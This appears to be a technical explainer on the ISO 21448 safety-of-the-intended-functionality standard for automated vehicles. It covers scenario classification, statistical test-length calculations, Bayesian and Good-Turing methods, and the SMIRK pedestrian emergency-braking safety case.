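In the earlier example of five candidate boxes, raising the confidence threshold to 0.75 removed the sign but also a real car. In the cause-and-effect model, a higher threshold reduces the risk of a collision from behind but increases the risk of hitting someone in front.

Suppose tests of a braking system give these results (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Unneeded hard braking per million km | Pedestrians missed per 1,000 encounters |
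|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 12 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 30 |

If the carmaker accepts at most 5 unneeded brakings and at most 10 missed pedestrians, none of these thresholds meets both limits. A threshold of 0.75 meets only the braking limit, while 0.35 and 0.50 meet only the pedestrian limit. The engineers have to change something else about the system.

An engineer who looked only at the road sign would have chosen 0.75 and reported that the problem was solved. Engineers therefore have to check a change against every hazard it could affect, including those that were acceptable before.

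### Single-point and multiple-point insufficiencies

A *single-point* functional insufficiency of one element leads directly to hazardous behaviour, while a *multiple-point* insufficiency does so only in combination with insufficiencies of other elements. If the braking system has only a camera, the detector's confusion of signs with vehicles is a single-point insufficiency, but adding a radar can make it a multiple-point one.

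*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) mentions that radar can report "ghosts", objects that do not exist, and that direct sunlight can blind cameras. How the system combines the two sensors determines which weaknesses are single-point.

| Rule | Unneeded braking for a sign | Missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Brake only if both sensors report an obstacle | Multiple-point: both must be wrong | Single-point: one miss is enough |
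| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | Single-point: one false report is enough | Multiple-point: both must miss |

Neither rule protects against both hazards. Engineers could use different rules for different cases, such as requiring radar confirmation before braking hard for a "car" on a motorway but not before braking for a pedestrian in a town. But the system would then depend on the detector's classifications, which may be wrong.

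A second sensor also helps less if the same conditions cause errors in both. Suppose the camera mistakes one sign in 1,000 for a vehicle and the radar wrongly confirms one sign in 100. If these errors were independent, both sensors would be wrong at one sign in 100,000. But suppose 1% of signs are large metal ones on bends, where the camera is wrong 5% of the time and the radar 50%, and at all other signs the rates are 0.05% and 0.5%. Each sensor's overall error rate is about the same as before, but both are wrong at about one sign in 4,000, which is 25 times as often as if their errors were independent.

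### The four scenario areas

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the goal as evaluating and reducing the risk in Areas 2 and 3. The road sign scenario starts in Area 3 because nobody knows that the car will brake for the sign. When a test car brakes for it, the scenario moves to Area 2. It moves to Area 1 after engineers change the system and show that it passes the sign safely.

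*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), written for NHTSA, reports interviews with experts about how their organisations find such scenarios. These organisations combine accident data, experience with older systems, structured brainstorming, simulation, and driving on roads and test tracks. For example, once a road test has revealed a new type of scenario, engineers can simulate many variations of it. The experts agreed that developers are unlikely ever to remove every scenario from Area 3. Those that remain are part of the risk the carmaker accepts when it sells the car.

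"Unknown" means unknown to the developers, so the classification depends on how well a company passes information on to them. In Tempe, Uber's operators knew that pedestrians crossed away from the crosswalk, so the scenario should have been in Area 2 before the crash.

Nobody can count the unknown scenarios in Area 3, although the diagram makes it look like a region that shrinks as engineers work through it. The total depends on how finely people divide the scenarios. One sign in low sun could be one scenario, or several thousand if each combination of sun angle and speed is counted separately. A carmaker can therefore learn little about the remaining risk from a list of solved scenarios unless it also knows how often its cars meet scenarios that are not on the list.

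### The loop of Clauses 5 to 13

The main activities are in Clauses 5 to 13 of the standard. Applied to the road sign, they might look like this:

| Clause | Activity | Road sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify and design the system | Describe an emergency brake with one camera, and the roads it is for |
| 6 | Identify and evaluate hazards | Rate unneeded braking on a motorway and set an acceptance criterion |
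| 7 | Look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Find out which signs resemble vehicles and how the car responds |
| 8 | Modify the function | Add a radar, then update the specification |
| 9 | Plan verification and validation | Choose the tests and the amount of driving |
| 10 | Evaluate known scenarios | Drive past signs that caused trouble before |
| 11 | Evaluate unknown scenarios | Drive on ordinary roads and look for new causes of braking |
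| 12 | Evaluate the result | Judge the remaining risk and recommend for or against release |
| 13 | Monitor the system in operation | Collect reports of unneeded braking from customers' cars |

According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, engineers modify the system under Clause 8 whenever the risk fails the acceptance criteria at the end of a step. They then return to Clause 5 to update the specification for the modified system. A problem that appears after the cars are on sale enters the same loop through Clause 13.

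Engineers can also stop the analysis early, because they need to look for causes only if the hazard could injure someone and is not controllable in general. They rate severity and controllability in Clause 6, much as they would under ISO 26262. Unneeded hard braking on a motorway clearly meets both conditions, but a brief, gentle slowing on an empty road might not.

The criteria from Clause 6 become *validation targets*, the values that test results must meet. Choosing these targets is one of the hardest parts of the process because they determine how far the test cars have to drive.

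### Four kinds of measures against the misread sign

Clause 8 has separate headings for system modification, functional restriction, handing over authority and addressing foreseeable misuse. Some of these measures are more useful than others for the road sign.

*System modification* addresses the cause. Engineers could retrain the detector with pictures of the troublesome signs, but this would also change how it behaves on other images, so they would have to repeat the tests for pedestrians. They could add the radar. They could also store the positions of signs in a map and have the car ignore any "vehicle" detected exactly where a sign should be, but then the car might not brake for a real car that had broken down in front of the sign. The modification can also be to hardware. ISO notes that the optical properties of the windscreen can affect a camera, and that a sensor's mounting position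 can expose it to vibration.

*Functional restriction* limits what the car can do in response to a mistake, without correcting the mistake itself. For instance, the system might brake at only 3 m/s² for the first second and keep braking only if the radar confirms the obstacle. At the sign, the car would then slow by 3 metres per second instead of 12, and the gap to the driver behind would shrink by 4.5 metres instead of 18.

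The restriction also lengthens the stopping distance for real obstacles. At 25 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² from the start needs 25² / (2 × 6), or about 52 metres, to stop. If it brakes gently for the first second, it covers 23.5 metres while slowing to 22 metres per second and then needs another 40, about 64 metres in total. The extra 12 metres could well determine whether it hits a queue of stationary traffic. A carmaker could justify the restriction only by showing that it prevents more harm than it causes.

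*Handing over authority* means giving control back to the driver. It is of little use once the car has started to brake for the sign, because the braking lasts two seconds and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has almost no time left to override it. It works better for conditions the car can recognise in advance. If low sun is blinding the camera, the car can switch off emergency braking and tell the driver. At levels 4 and 5 there is no driver to take over, so the system has to reach a *minimal risk condition* by itself, perhaps by stopping at the side of the road.

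Measures against misuse depend on whether it is *direct* or *indirect*. In direct misuse, a person creates the circumstances in which the system behaves hazardously, such as by using a highway function in a city, where it does not react to stop signs. Indirect misuse makes the consequences harder to control or more severe. ISO's examples are a driver who falls asleep while supervising a level 2 system and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt. Both kinds contributed to the Williston crash, in which the driver used Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic and did not watch the road.

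An emergency brake switches itself on, so a driver has little chance to misuse it. Misuse matters more with a level 2 driving system, which could make the same mistake with the sign. Preventing its use in towns would keep it away from many confusing signs, and a camera that watches the driver could help ensure that someone is ready to override the braking. The camera may also have insufficiencies. ISO describes a case in which harm requires an inattentive driver, one triggering condition that leads the car onto a wrong path, and another that stops the camera from noticing the inattention.

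### From the 2019 specification to the second edition

ISO first published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* in 2019 as a publicly available specification, a type of document it can issue before a full standard. Only the objectives were binding, and a company could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it had achieved them. The full standard, published in June 2022, is 181 pages long, over three times the length of the specification.

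| | 2019 specification | 2022 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Automation levels | 1 and 2, with possible use for higher levels | 1 to 5 |
| What starts the chain | Triggering event | Triggering condition |
| Technical limit | Performance limitation | Performance insufficiency |
| Foreseeable misuse | Part of the definition of SOTIF | A triggering condition or a reason for poor control |
| Monitoring after sale | No clause of its own | Clause 13 |

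In 2019, ISO gave the whole road sign episode, from misidentification to braking, as an example of a triggering event. In 2022, ISO kept the example but added that the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification, while the poor accuracy is a property of the braking system. This distinction lets engineers use evidence from traffic to estimate how often the circumstance occurs, and tests of the detector to estimate how often it fails in that circumstance.

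Machine learning also became more prominent. The 2019 introduction mentions it in passing. The 2022 introduction describes problems such as incorrect perception and lack of robustness as particularly relevant to systems that use it. The 2022 overview of standards also explicitly assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448, an entry absent from the 2019 and 2021 overviews.

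ISO began revising ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, on 14 October 2025. The second edition entered the working draft stage on 3 July 2026, with its stated scope unchanged from 2022. The first edition was published more than a year after voting on its 2021 draft ended. The second has not reached that vote, so it is unlikely to appear before 2028.

### NHTSA's comparison with ISO 26262

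Becker and colleagues applied the 2019 specification to a generic level 3 "highway chauffeur", which steers and controls its speed on highways while a person remains ready to take over. The specification did not formally cover level 3, but ISO allowed this use. They looked only at staying in the lane and changing lanes. They combined the SOTIF process with the concept phase of ISO 26262 to see where the two overlap.

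Functional safety and safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) share much of their early work. In both, engineers describe the system, identify vehicle-level hazards, assess the risks and can derive the same safety goals. Engineers used two methods to find hazards. In a *hazard and operability study*, analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each function. In *systems-theoretic process analysis*, they ask when giving or withholding a control action would be dangerous. Becker and colleagues note that one such analysis can serve both standards if the analysts then assign electronic failures to functional safety, and technical limits or foreseeable misuse to SOTIF.

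The differences come from the need to know what the sensors can do.

| | ISO 26262 | 2019 SOTIF specification |
|---|---|---|
| System description | Need not name particular technologies | Has to include sensor types and main algorithms |
| Risk rating | Leads to an ASIL | No ASIL |
| Safety goals | Required | Not required |
| Main result of the concept work | Functional safety concept | Functional modifications |

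Engineers can rate the loss of steering before anyone has picked a camera, but they cannot yet say whether glare will hide a lane marking. The camera or radar they later select may introduce new limitations, so they may have to repeat the SOTIF analysis.

Becker and colleagues identified four vehicle-level hazards, such as leaving the lane and changing into an occupied space. For these hazards, they listed 59 potential triggering events from the limits of sensors, algorithms and other system parts, and 22 from foreseeable misuse. They also listed 126 possible countermeasures. To help analysts think of scenarios, they compiled 210 variables, many from the coding scheme of a US database of fatal crashes.

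The crash data suggested some triggering events that are easy to overlook. When lane markings are missing, a lane-keeping system may follow the vehicle ahead, which may be swerving. The system could compare that vehicle's path with fixed landmarks. Another example is a crosswind or black ice that the camera cannot detect. The system could detect the effect by comparing its planned path with the car's actual path.

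These lists are useful examples of what a careful analysis produces. They do not show that the countermeasures work, because the study included no simulation or testing, and the highway chauffeur was not a real product. The number of triggering events also cannot indicate how complete the list is.

### The objection that an insufficiency is a systematic fault

A critic could say that none of this required a new category, because the misread sign already counts as a systematic fault. The argument seems even stronger for insufficiencies of specification, since safety engineers have long treated a missing or wrong requirement as a systematic fault. If so, ISO 26262 already applied, and carmakers needed better practice more than another standard.

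The 2021 draft already contained ISO's reply that the measures against these insufficiencies differ from those in ISO 26262 and complement them. In this reply, ISO drops the argument about names and relies on what engineers have to do. ISO adds that teams can use both standards when they collect requirements.

This reply is convincing for performance insufficiencies, because engineers cannot fix a detector the way they would fix a missing unit conversion. They have to estimate how often it will be wrong and limit the consequences. The reply is weaker for insufficiencies of specification. If a path-prediction rule omits pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, engineers write the missing rule and test it, as they would under ISO 26262. In such cases, ISO 21448 mainly adds a systematic search for missing rules.

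Czarnecki and Kuwajima write that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both deal with the functional insufficiencies of components, but that ISO 26262 does not yet cover those of AI components sufficiently. Because the standards overlap, each of two teams may assume that the other is responsible for a problem. For example, a badly chosen confidence threshold could plausibly go to either team. Which team takes the problem matters less than that one of them does, and that it does not close the case just because the software matches its specification.

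## Setting an acceptable error rate and testing for unknown scenarios

A carmaker cannot promise that its emergency brake will never mistake a sign for a car. It has to decide how often such a mistake is acceptable (the acceptance criterion) and what test results would support the claim that its cars stay within that limit (the validation target). ISO's example of an acceptance criterion is one accident per X kilometres, with X taken from traffic statistics. Its example of a validation target is a run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour.

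### Where the limit comes from

Under ISO 21448, a carmaker can justify its choice of X by showing that the new system is at least as safe as existing ones, that it prevents more harm than it causes, or that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The criteria don't have to be numerical. For an unwanted steering correction, the standard suggests a comparison with a gust of side wind, which drivers can handle. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the standard mostly promotes numerical criteria but never requires anyone to quantify a risk.

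An annex to the standard calculates a limit for false braking, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the calculation. The car may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Suppose the cars in a country drive 700 billion kilometres a year and have 140,000 such collisions (invented figures). That is one collision per 5 million kilometres or, at an average of 50 km/h, one per 100,000 hours.

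This limit is strict in that most unneeded braking does not end in a collision, but lenient in that emergency braking prevents only some of the collisions that human drivers cause. Engineers can make the limit stricter with a safety factor.

### How long the test has to be

Suppose false braking occurs at a constant average rate of *R* per hour, and each event is independent of the others. The number of events in *T* hours then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of no events is e^(−*RT*). A car whose true rate is exactly at the limit could therefore pass an event-free test by luck. To be confident at level *C*, engineers make the test long enough that this chance is only 1 − *C*:

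e^(−*RT*) = 1 − *C*, so *T* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*.

Showing with 95% confidence that false braking is rarer than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of driving without an event, because the required multiple is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. A hundred test cars, each driven eight hours a day, would need about a year.

Engineers can also plan a test that allows one event. They then need e^(−*RT*)(1 + *RT*) = 0.05, which gives *RT* = 4.74 and a test of about 474,000 hours. The longer test benefits the carmaker because a good system is more likely to pass it.

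| True rate of false braking | Chance of passing 300,000 hours with no event | Chance of passing 474,000 hours with at most one event |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 5% | 5% |
| Half the limit | 22% | 31% |
| A tenth of the limit | 74% | 92% |

A car that is twice as good as required will probably fail either test, so the carmaker needs a system several times better than the limit to have a reasonable chance of proving that it meets the limit.

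The confidence level is also a choice, because the standard does not set one. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's example uses only 67%, which would reduce the event-free test to about 111,000 hours. Raising the level to 99% would make the test about four times as long.

Engineers must set the test's length and the permitted number of events in advance. Suppose they plan for 300,000 hours without an event, see one, and decide to continue to 474,000 hours. A car whose event rate is exactly at the acceptable limit then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore hold that a failed test must start again. Sequential tests avoid this problem because they let engineers check the results as they arrive. But at 99% confidence, a sequential test can finish sooner than an event-free run only if engineers accept at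 least a 92% chance of rejecting a system that is better than required.

The formula also assumes that the test driving resembles the customers' driving. If a hundred cars drive the same 50-kilometre loop all year, they pass the same signs thousands of times. The detector will probably misread a given sign on many passes or on hardly any, so most of those hours add little new evidence.

### Why deaths are harder to test for than false braking

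In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on engineering.com, they found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The formula above gives the same result, since 3.0 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

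Answering some of the report's other questions would take hundreds of billions of miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. Road tests may still work for false braking, because engineers can count it directly and a carmaker may accept it far more often than deaths.

The difficulty grows with the level of automation. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a document on automated driving, which suggests that level 3 systems need about as much test driving as current level 2 systems. The calculation in ISO 21448 would require far more, so the draft's suggestion makes sense only if other evidence makes up for the missing test driving.

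### Counting harm instead of braking

Carmakers can shorten the test by taking into account that most false braking harms nobody. The standard's annex divides the accepted rate of harm by three probabilities: that the braking happens in a situation where it could do harm, that nobody then brings the situation under control, and that the result is severe enough to count.

Suppose another car is close behind in one in ten cases of false braking, and its driver fails to avoid a collision in one in five of those. If the carmaker accepts one such collision per 100,000 hours and counts all of them, it can accept one false braking every 2,000 hours (100,000 × 0.1 × 0.2). An event-free test then takes 6,000 hours instead of 300,000.

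A fiftyfold reduction based on two estimates should be treated with some suspicion. Putze and colleagues make three objections to the annex's method. First, the probabilities need further conditions, because the severity of a collision depends on what the car did as well as on whether anyone could control the situation. Second, several kinds of hazardous behaviour can cause the same harm, so the accepted rate has to be divided among them. Third, the probabilities depend on the system. For example, a driving function that works only in traffic jams nearly always has another car close behind, so a figure from ordinary traffic would be too low.

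All three objections seem right, and engineers can answer the first two by writing out the calculation more fully. The third takes more work to answer, because engineers have to measure the probabilities again for each new system.

### From errors per image to hazards per hour

Tests of a detector usually give errors per image, while the acceptance criterion is in events per hour. Multiplying per-image error rates to get the chance of a run of errors is valid only if errors in successive images are independent. Under that assumption, a detector that misses a pedestrian in 1% of images would miss five times in a row with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. At 30 images a second, that would be one such run in about 93,000 hours with a pedestrian in view, just short of meeting a limit of one in 100,000 hours.

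This calculation ignores the correlation between misses in successive images, where the same glare or dark coat persists. Suppose the detector misses most pedestrians in 0.6% of the images they appear in, but misses one pedestrian in 200 in 80% of images because of their clothing. The average miss rate per image is still 1%, so it cannot distinguish this detector from one whose misses are independent. But the chance of five misses in a row is now about 0.005 × 0.8⁵, or one in 600, which is 16 million times the first answer.

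Correlation between images also reduces the effective size of a test set. With 10,000 independent images, an error rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. If the images come from 200 encounters of 50 images each, and the detector gets each encounter either entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points.

Engineers therefore have to count encounters. For a pedestrian, they record whether the system detected the person before the last moment at which braking would have prevented a collision. For a road sign, they record whether the false "car" lasted long enough to set off the brakes. The rate of hazards is then

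hazards per hour = encounters per hour × share of encounters with a dangerous error.

If a car comes upon a pedestrian in its path once every ten hours, a limit of one dangerous miss per 100,000 hours allows one dangerous miss per 10,000 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the car meets this limit, engineers need about 30,000 separate encounters without a dangerous miss.

Those encounters also have to cover the right conditions. Engineers can divide an overall criterion into validation targets for classes of scenario, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes, so that good results in daylight cannot hide poor ones at night. For single elements such as a detector, ISO 21448 uses the term "performance targets" without defining it. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026)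 notes this gap and adds that none of the earlier studies it reviews examined whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

### Triggers nobody has seen yet

Testing by class of scenario works only for classes that somebody has thought of. Unknown hazardous scenarios, Area 3 of the standard, are difficult because they tend to come from a *long tail* of triggering conditions. Each condition is very rare, but there are enough of them to matter together.

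Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of trigger, and each occurs on average once in 100,000 drives, so something goes wrong on about one drive in 100. After 10,000 drives, the engineers have seen about 95 kinds, nearly all of them only once. Even if they fix all 95 perfectly, the failure rate falls only from 1% of drives to about 0.9%.

A method known as the *Good-Turing estimate* can reveal this situation. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The chance that the next drive brings a new kind of trigger is roughly

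*N*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of drives and *N*₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once. If engineers have seen 12 kinds once in 10,000 drives, the estimate is 12 / 10,000, or 0.12%.

This works because the next drive should be much like any of the 10,000 already recorded. The trigger on a recorded drive would have been new to someone who knew only the other 9,999 drives if it occurred on none of them. This is true of 12 drives, so the estimated chance that the next drive has a new trigger is 12 in 10,000. In the long-tail example, about 90 kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is 0.9%, which matches the true rate of the unseen kinds.

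With a count as small as 12, luck alone puts the true figure anywhere between roughly 0.05% and 0.2%. The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- The next drives resemble the recorded ones. Ten thousand summer drives say little about snow.
- The car's software stays the same.
- Someone notices every trigger. A pedestrian who was missed but stepped back in time may never enter the record.
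- Engineers divide triggers into kinds consistently. With a finer division, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise.

Even a sound estimate does not show how dangerous the new triggers will be. And 0.12% is not small for a widely used product. At a million drives a day, it would mean about 1,200 drives with an unfamiliar trigger on the first day.

A trigger that occurs on average once in 10,000 drives has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 drives. Betschinske and colleagues cite a method by Hauer and colleagues that uses this kind of reasoning to judge how complete a collection of scenarios is.

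Adee (2023) is more pessimistic in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, arguing that engineers can never dismiss unknown triggers in an open environment. He considers any number for them an expert's guess, because uncertainty that an algorithm can quantify is no longer complete ignorance. The Good-Turing method partly answers this objection, because it estimates how often something new will appear without having to describe it. However, the estimate is not reliable if the world has changed since the drives took place.

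Adee also shows how data can turn an unknown trigger into a known one. His experts had listed causes of missed vehicles in lidar data, such as occlusion and reflections. He searched for scenes where the detector missed more vehicles than the experts' model predicted and found that traffic density was a further trigger, which a carmaker can then test for deliberately.

### What simulation and scenario sampling add

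Most hours of ordinary driving contain nothing difficult, so Ploeg and colleagues propose building harder tests from recorded traffic. They break recordings into events, such as another car changing lanes, and describe each event by a few numbers, such as the car's speed and distance. They then estimate how these numbers are distributed in real traffic and draw simulated scenarios mostly from the dangerous end of the distribution.

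Drawing too many dangerous scenarios would exaggerate the risk, so engineers correct for it with *importance sampling*, which weights each result by how common the scenario is in traffic divided by how common it is in the test. Suppose one lane change in 10,000 is dangerously close, and the car hits the other vehicle in 2% of those. The true rate is two collisions per million lane changes. If engineers simulate 10,000 lane changes and make half of them dangerously close, they see about 100 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which matches the true rate of two per million. If dangerously close lane changes were only as common in the test as in traffic, engineers would need about 50 million simulations to see 100 collisions.

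Ding Zhao, Henry Lam and colleagues (2016) applied this to a simulated automated car in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios*, modelling lane changes on recordings of human drivers in Michigan. Their method was about 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic, so 1,000 simulated miles exposed the car to the challenges of 2 to 20 million miles on the road.

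The result is impressive but covers only one type of conflict, described by a few numbers. A misread sign is much harder to treat this way, because engineers would have to know how often each combination of sign, sun and bend occurs, and the simulator would have to produce images that mislead the detector just as real ones do. Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors and surroundings too inaccurate for simulation to replace road tests completely. Sampling also draws from the kinds of scenario that engineers have described, so it explores rare versions of known problems better than it explores unknown problems.

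Near misses also let engineers learn more from each hour of real driving. Engineers record how close the car comes to a collision, fit a distribution to the most extreme values and extrapolate to collisions. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics from much less driving than an event-free test would need. However, the estimated rates depended heavily on how closeness was measured. A detector may also suddenly mistake a sign for a car without any near miss beforehand.

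### When an update voids the mileage

All these results are for one version of the software, and a retrained detector may fail where the old one succeeded. On a strict view, test driving must start over after every update, so a carmaker with four updates a year would need 300,000 new hours each quarter.

The industry usually responds by running the new software on old recordings. This works reasonably well for testing false braking, because engineers only need to know whether the new version would have braked. It works less well for a system that steers, because the recorded traffic cannot react to its decisions. Changing the camera or moving it can also make the recordings unrepresentative.

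#### Using earlier evidence

Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to give some weight to earlier evidence. They start with a *prior*, a distribution expressing their beliefs about the rate before the test, and update it with the results. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, an event-free test still has to last 300,000 hours. The formula in ISO 21448 itself comes from a Bayesian paper, Littlewood and Wright's *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (1997).

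Littlewood and Wright showed that when software fails during a test and is repaired, treating the repaired version as entirely new is not always cautious, because it discards the failure as well as the hours without one. If a car brakes falsely after 10,000 hours and the engineers fix the cause, it needs 300,000 more hours of testing as a new system. If the engineers instead keep the failure on the record, as though the repair had achieved nothing, they need 474,000 hours in total, or 464,000 more. After a failure at 250,000 hours, the same calculation requires only 224,000 more. This approach measures how strongly engineers should believe in the system. It permits the extension that the earlier test ruled out because it does not limit how often a bad system would pass.

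To shorten the test, engineers need a more favourable prior, and an optimistic one can produce almost any answer. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues limit this danger with *conservative Bayesian inference*. Engineers commit themselves to a single statement, for instance that they are 90% sure the rate is below one in a million hours. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits the statement. Write θ for the initial confidence, ε for the rate in the statement and *R* for the limit. After *T* hours without an event, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

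θe^(−ε*T*) / (θe^(−ε*T*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*RT*)).

With a limit of one in 100,000 hours and a target of 95% confidence, this gives:

| Initial confidence that the rate is below one in a million hours | Event-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |

Strong earlier evidence reduces the required driving by almost three quarters, but weak evidence doesn't reduce it at all. After an update, the 90% has to come from the old version's record and from reasons to think that the new version is no worse. Such reasons are easy to give when the update corrects a unit conversion, but hard to give when it retrains a network. Betschinske and colleagues, who received funding from the car supplier Continental, found no standard method for turning such knowledge into a prior, and they recommend using the neutral prior until a standard method exists.

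#### Testing the parts separately

Vaicenavicius and colleagues (2021) proposed a component-level argument that ISO 21448 includes in an annex. A dangerous miss requires both an object in the way and a failure to detect it in time, so engineers can estimate the two separately. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95% confidence.

In the earlier example, a car comes upon a pedestrian in its path at most once every ten hours. Engineers can establish this with a few hundred hours of driving. They then need about 37,000 encounters without a dangerous miss. Waiting for these on the road would take 370,000 hours, longer than the original test, so splitting the problem saves time only if engineers collect encounters elsewhere, from recordings or on a test track. After a software update, they repeat only the detection part if the update does not change where or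 how the car drives.

The collected encounters must be as varied as those on the road. Thirty-seven thousand crossings by the same dummy on a dry track would demonstrate very little, and the result will not account for a trigger that nobody has recorded or staged. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving, including this one and Bayesian methods, and concluded that none could fully replace test driving. Even scenario-based testing needs data from real roads to check whether its scenarios cover what cars encounter there.

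## Applying the standard to a learned detector, from 2022

Test results alone do not show that a car is safe, so engineers also write a *safety case*, an argument that links claims about a system in a stated use to the evidence for them. Carmakers seldom publish theirs, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a complete one for a learned component. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that a Swedish research project built for a driving simulator. The project followed the draft of ISO 21448 for the whole system and AMLAS, a method from the University of York, for the learned component. AMLAS requires 34 items of evidence, including a description of the roads and a log of known errors.

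### The road and the chain of checks

SMIRK's operational design domain is very simple. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, by day, in clear weather, with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The pedestrian has to be upright, because SMIRK is not meant to recognise people who are sitting or lying on the road.

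The car brakes only if several checks agree:

1. A radar detects an object and a conventional routine calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. It is a version of YOLOv5, a widely used open-source network.
3. If it finds one, another network, the *monitor*, checks whether the object resembles the training images.
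4. A set of conventional rules removes absurd results, such as flying pedestrians.

If the object passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can. Each check prevents some unneeded braking but adds another way to miss a pedestrian.

### Requirements for the detector

SMIRK's main safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The project rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but easy to control, since the driver can still brake. It rated unnecessary braking as severe and almost impossible to control. That second rating suits ordinary roads better than SMIRK's roads, where nobody is driving behind the car.

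The engineers then wrote numerical requirements for the detector. For example, it must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. Borg and colleagues took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in tests that it was workable for SMIRK. They did not derive it from an accepted accident rate, so a detector can meet this requirement without meeting an acceptance criterion.

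The detector's box also has to fit the true box closely enough to count as correct. The engineers divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and require at least 0.5. A predicted box that covers exactly the left half of the true one scores 0.5 and just passes. If the box around a real pedestrian scores lower, the detection counts as false, although braking for that pedestrian would be right. The project team found this so confusing that they recommend internal training on it.

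### Simulated people and simple shapes

Scripts in the simulator produced all the images. The engineers ran 616 scenarios with each of eight human figures. In 560 of these, the figure crossed the road at various speeds, angles and distances, and in the rest it moved along the road. They also ran 100 scenarios with simple shapes that should not trigger braking. They kept the human figures in separate data sets.

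| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business casual | Cylinder |
| Developers' own tests | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Independent verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Engineers who had not worked on the detector ran the verification. The split is a fair test of whether the detector recognises people it was not trained on. It also leaves only three people in the training images, none of them a child.

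Simulation removes most labelling errors, because the simulator records exactly where each pedestrian is. Its main weakness is in the images without pedestrians. A simulated scene contains only what someone scripts, so the training data lacks the bins, posts and parked trailers of a real road. Borg and colleagues had to add cylinders to the training data before the detector could tell people from simple shapes. They do not settle how engineers should specify such negative examples for simulated data.

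### How the monitor works

SMIRK's monitor is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The engineers trained it on the detector's training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. With *x*ᵢ for the original pixel values and *x*′ᵢ for the rebuilt ones, its error is

(1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)².

SMIRK rejects an object if this error exceeds 0.004. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an image whose pixels are all off by 0.05 has an error of 0.0025 and passes. If they are off by 0.08, the error is 0.0064 and the monitor rejects the object.

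At first the engineers gave the monitor the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road barely changed the error because the background outweighed it. They then gave the monitor only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. This worked better for objects, but the monitor probably lost much of its ability to recognise fog.

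The monitor could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person at close range, because few training images showed pedestrians that close. SMIRK therefore uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away. SMIRK never reverses a rejection. This keeps the decision stable on a road with only one object, but one mistaken rejection then prevents braking for the rest of the encounter.

### What the verification found

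The engineers set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448 so that no more than 0.1% of images in the tuning data would produce false detections. On the verification images, which contained new people and new shapes, the false detection rate was twice that limit. SMIRK met the limit only with its monitor, which rejected every simple shape.

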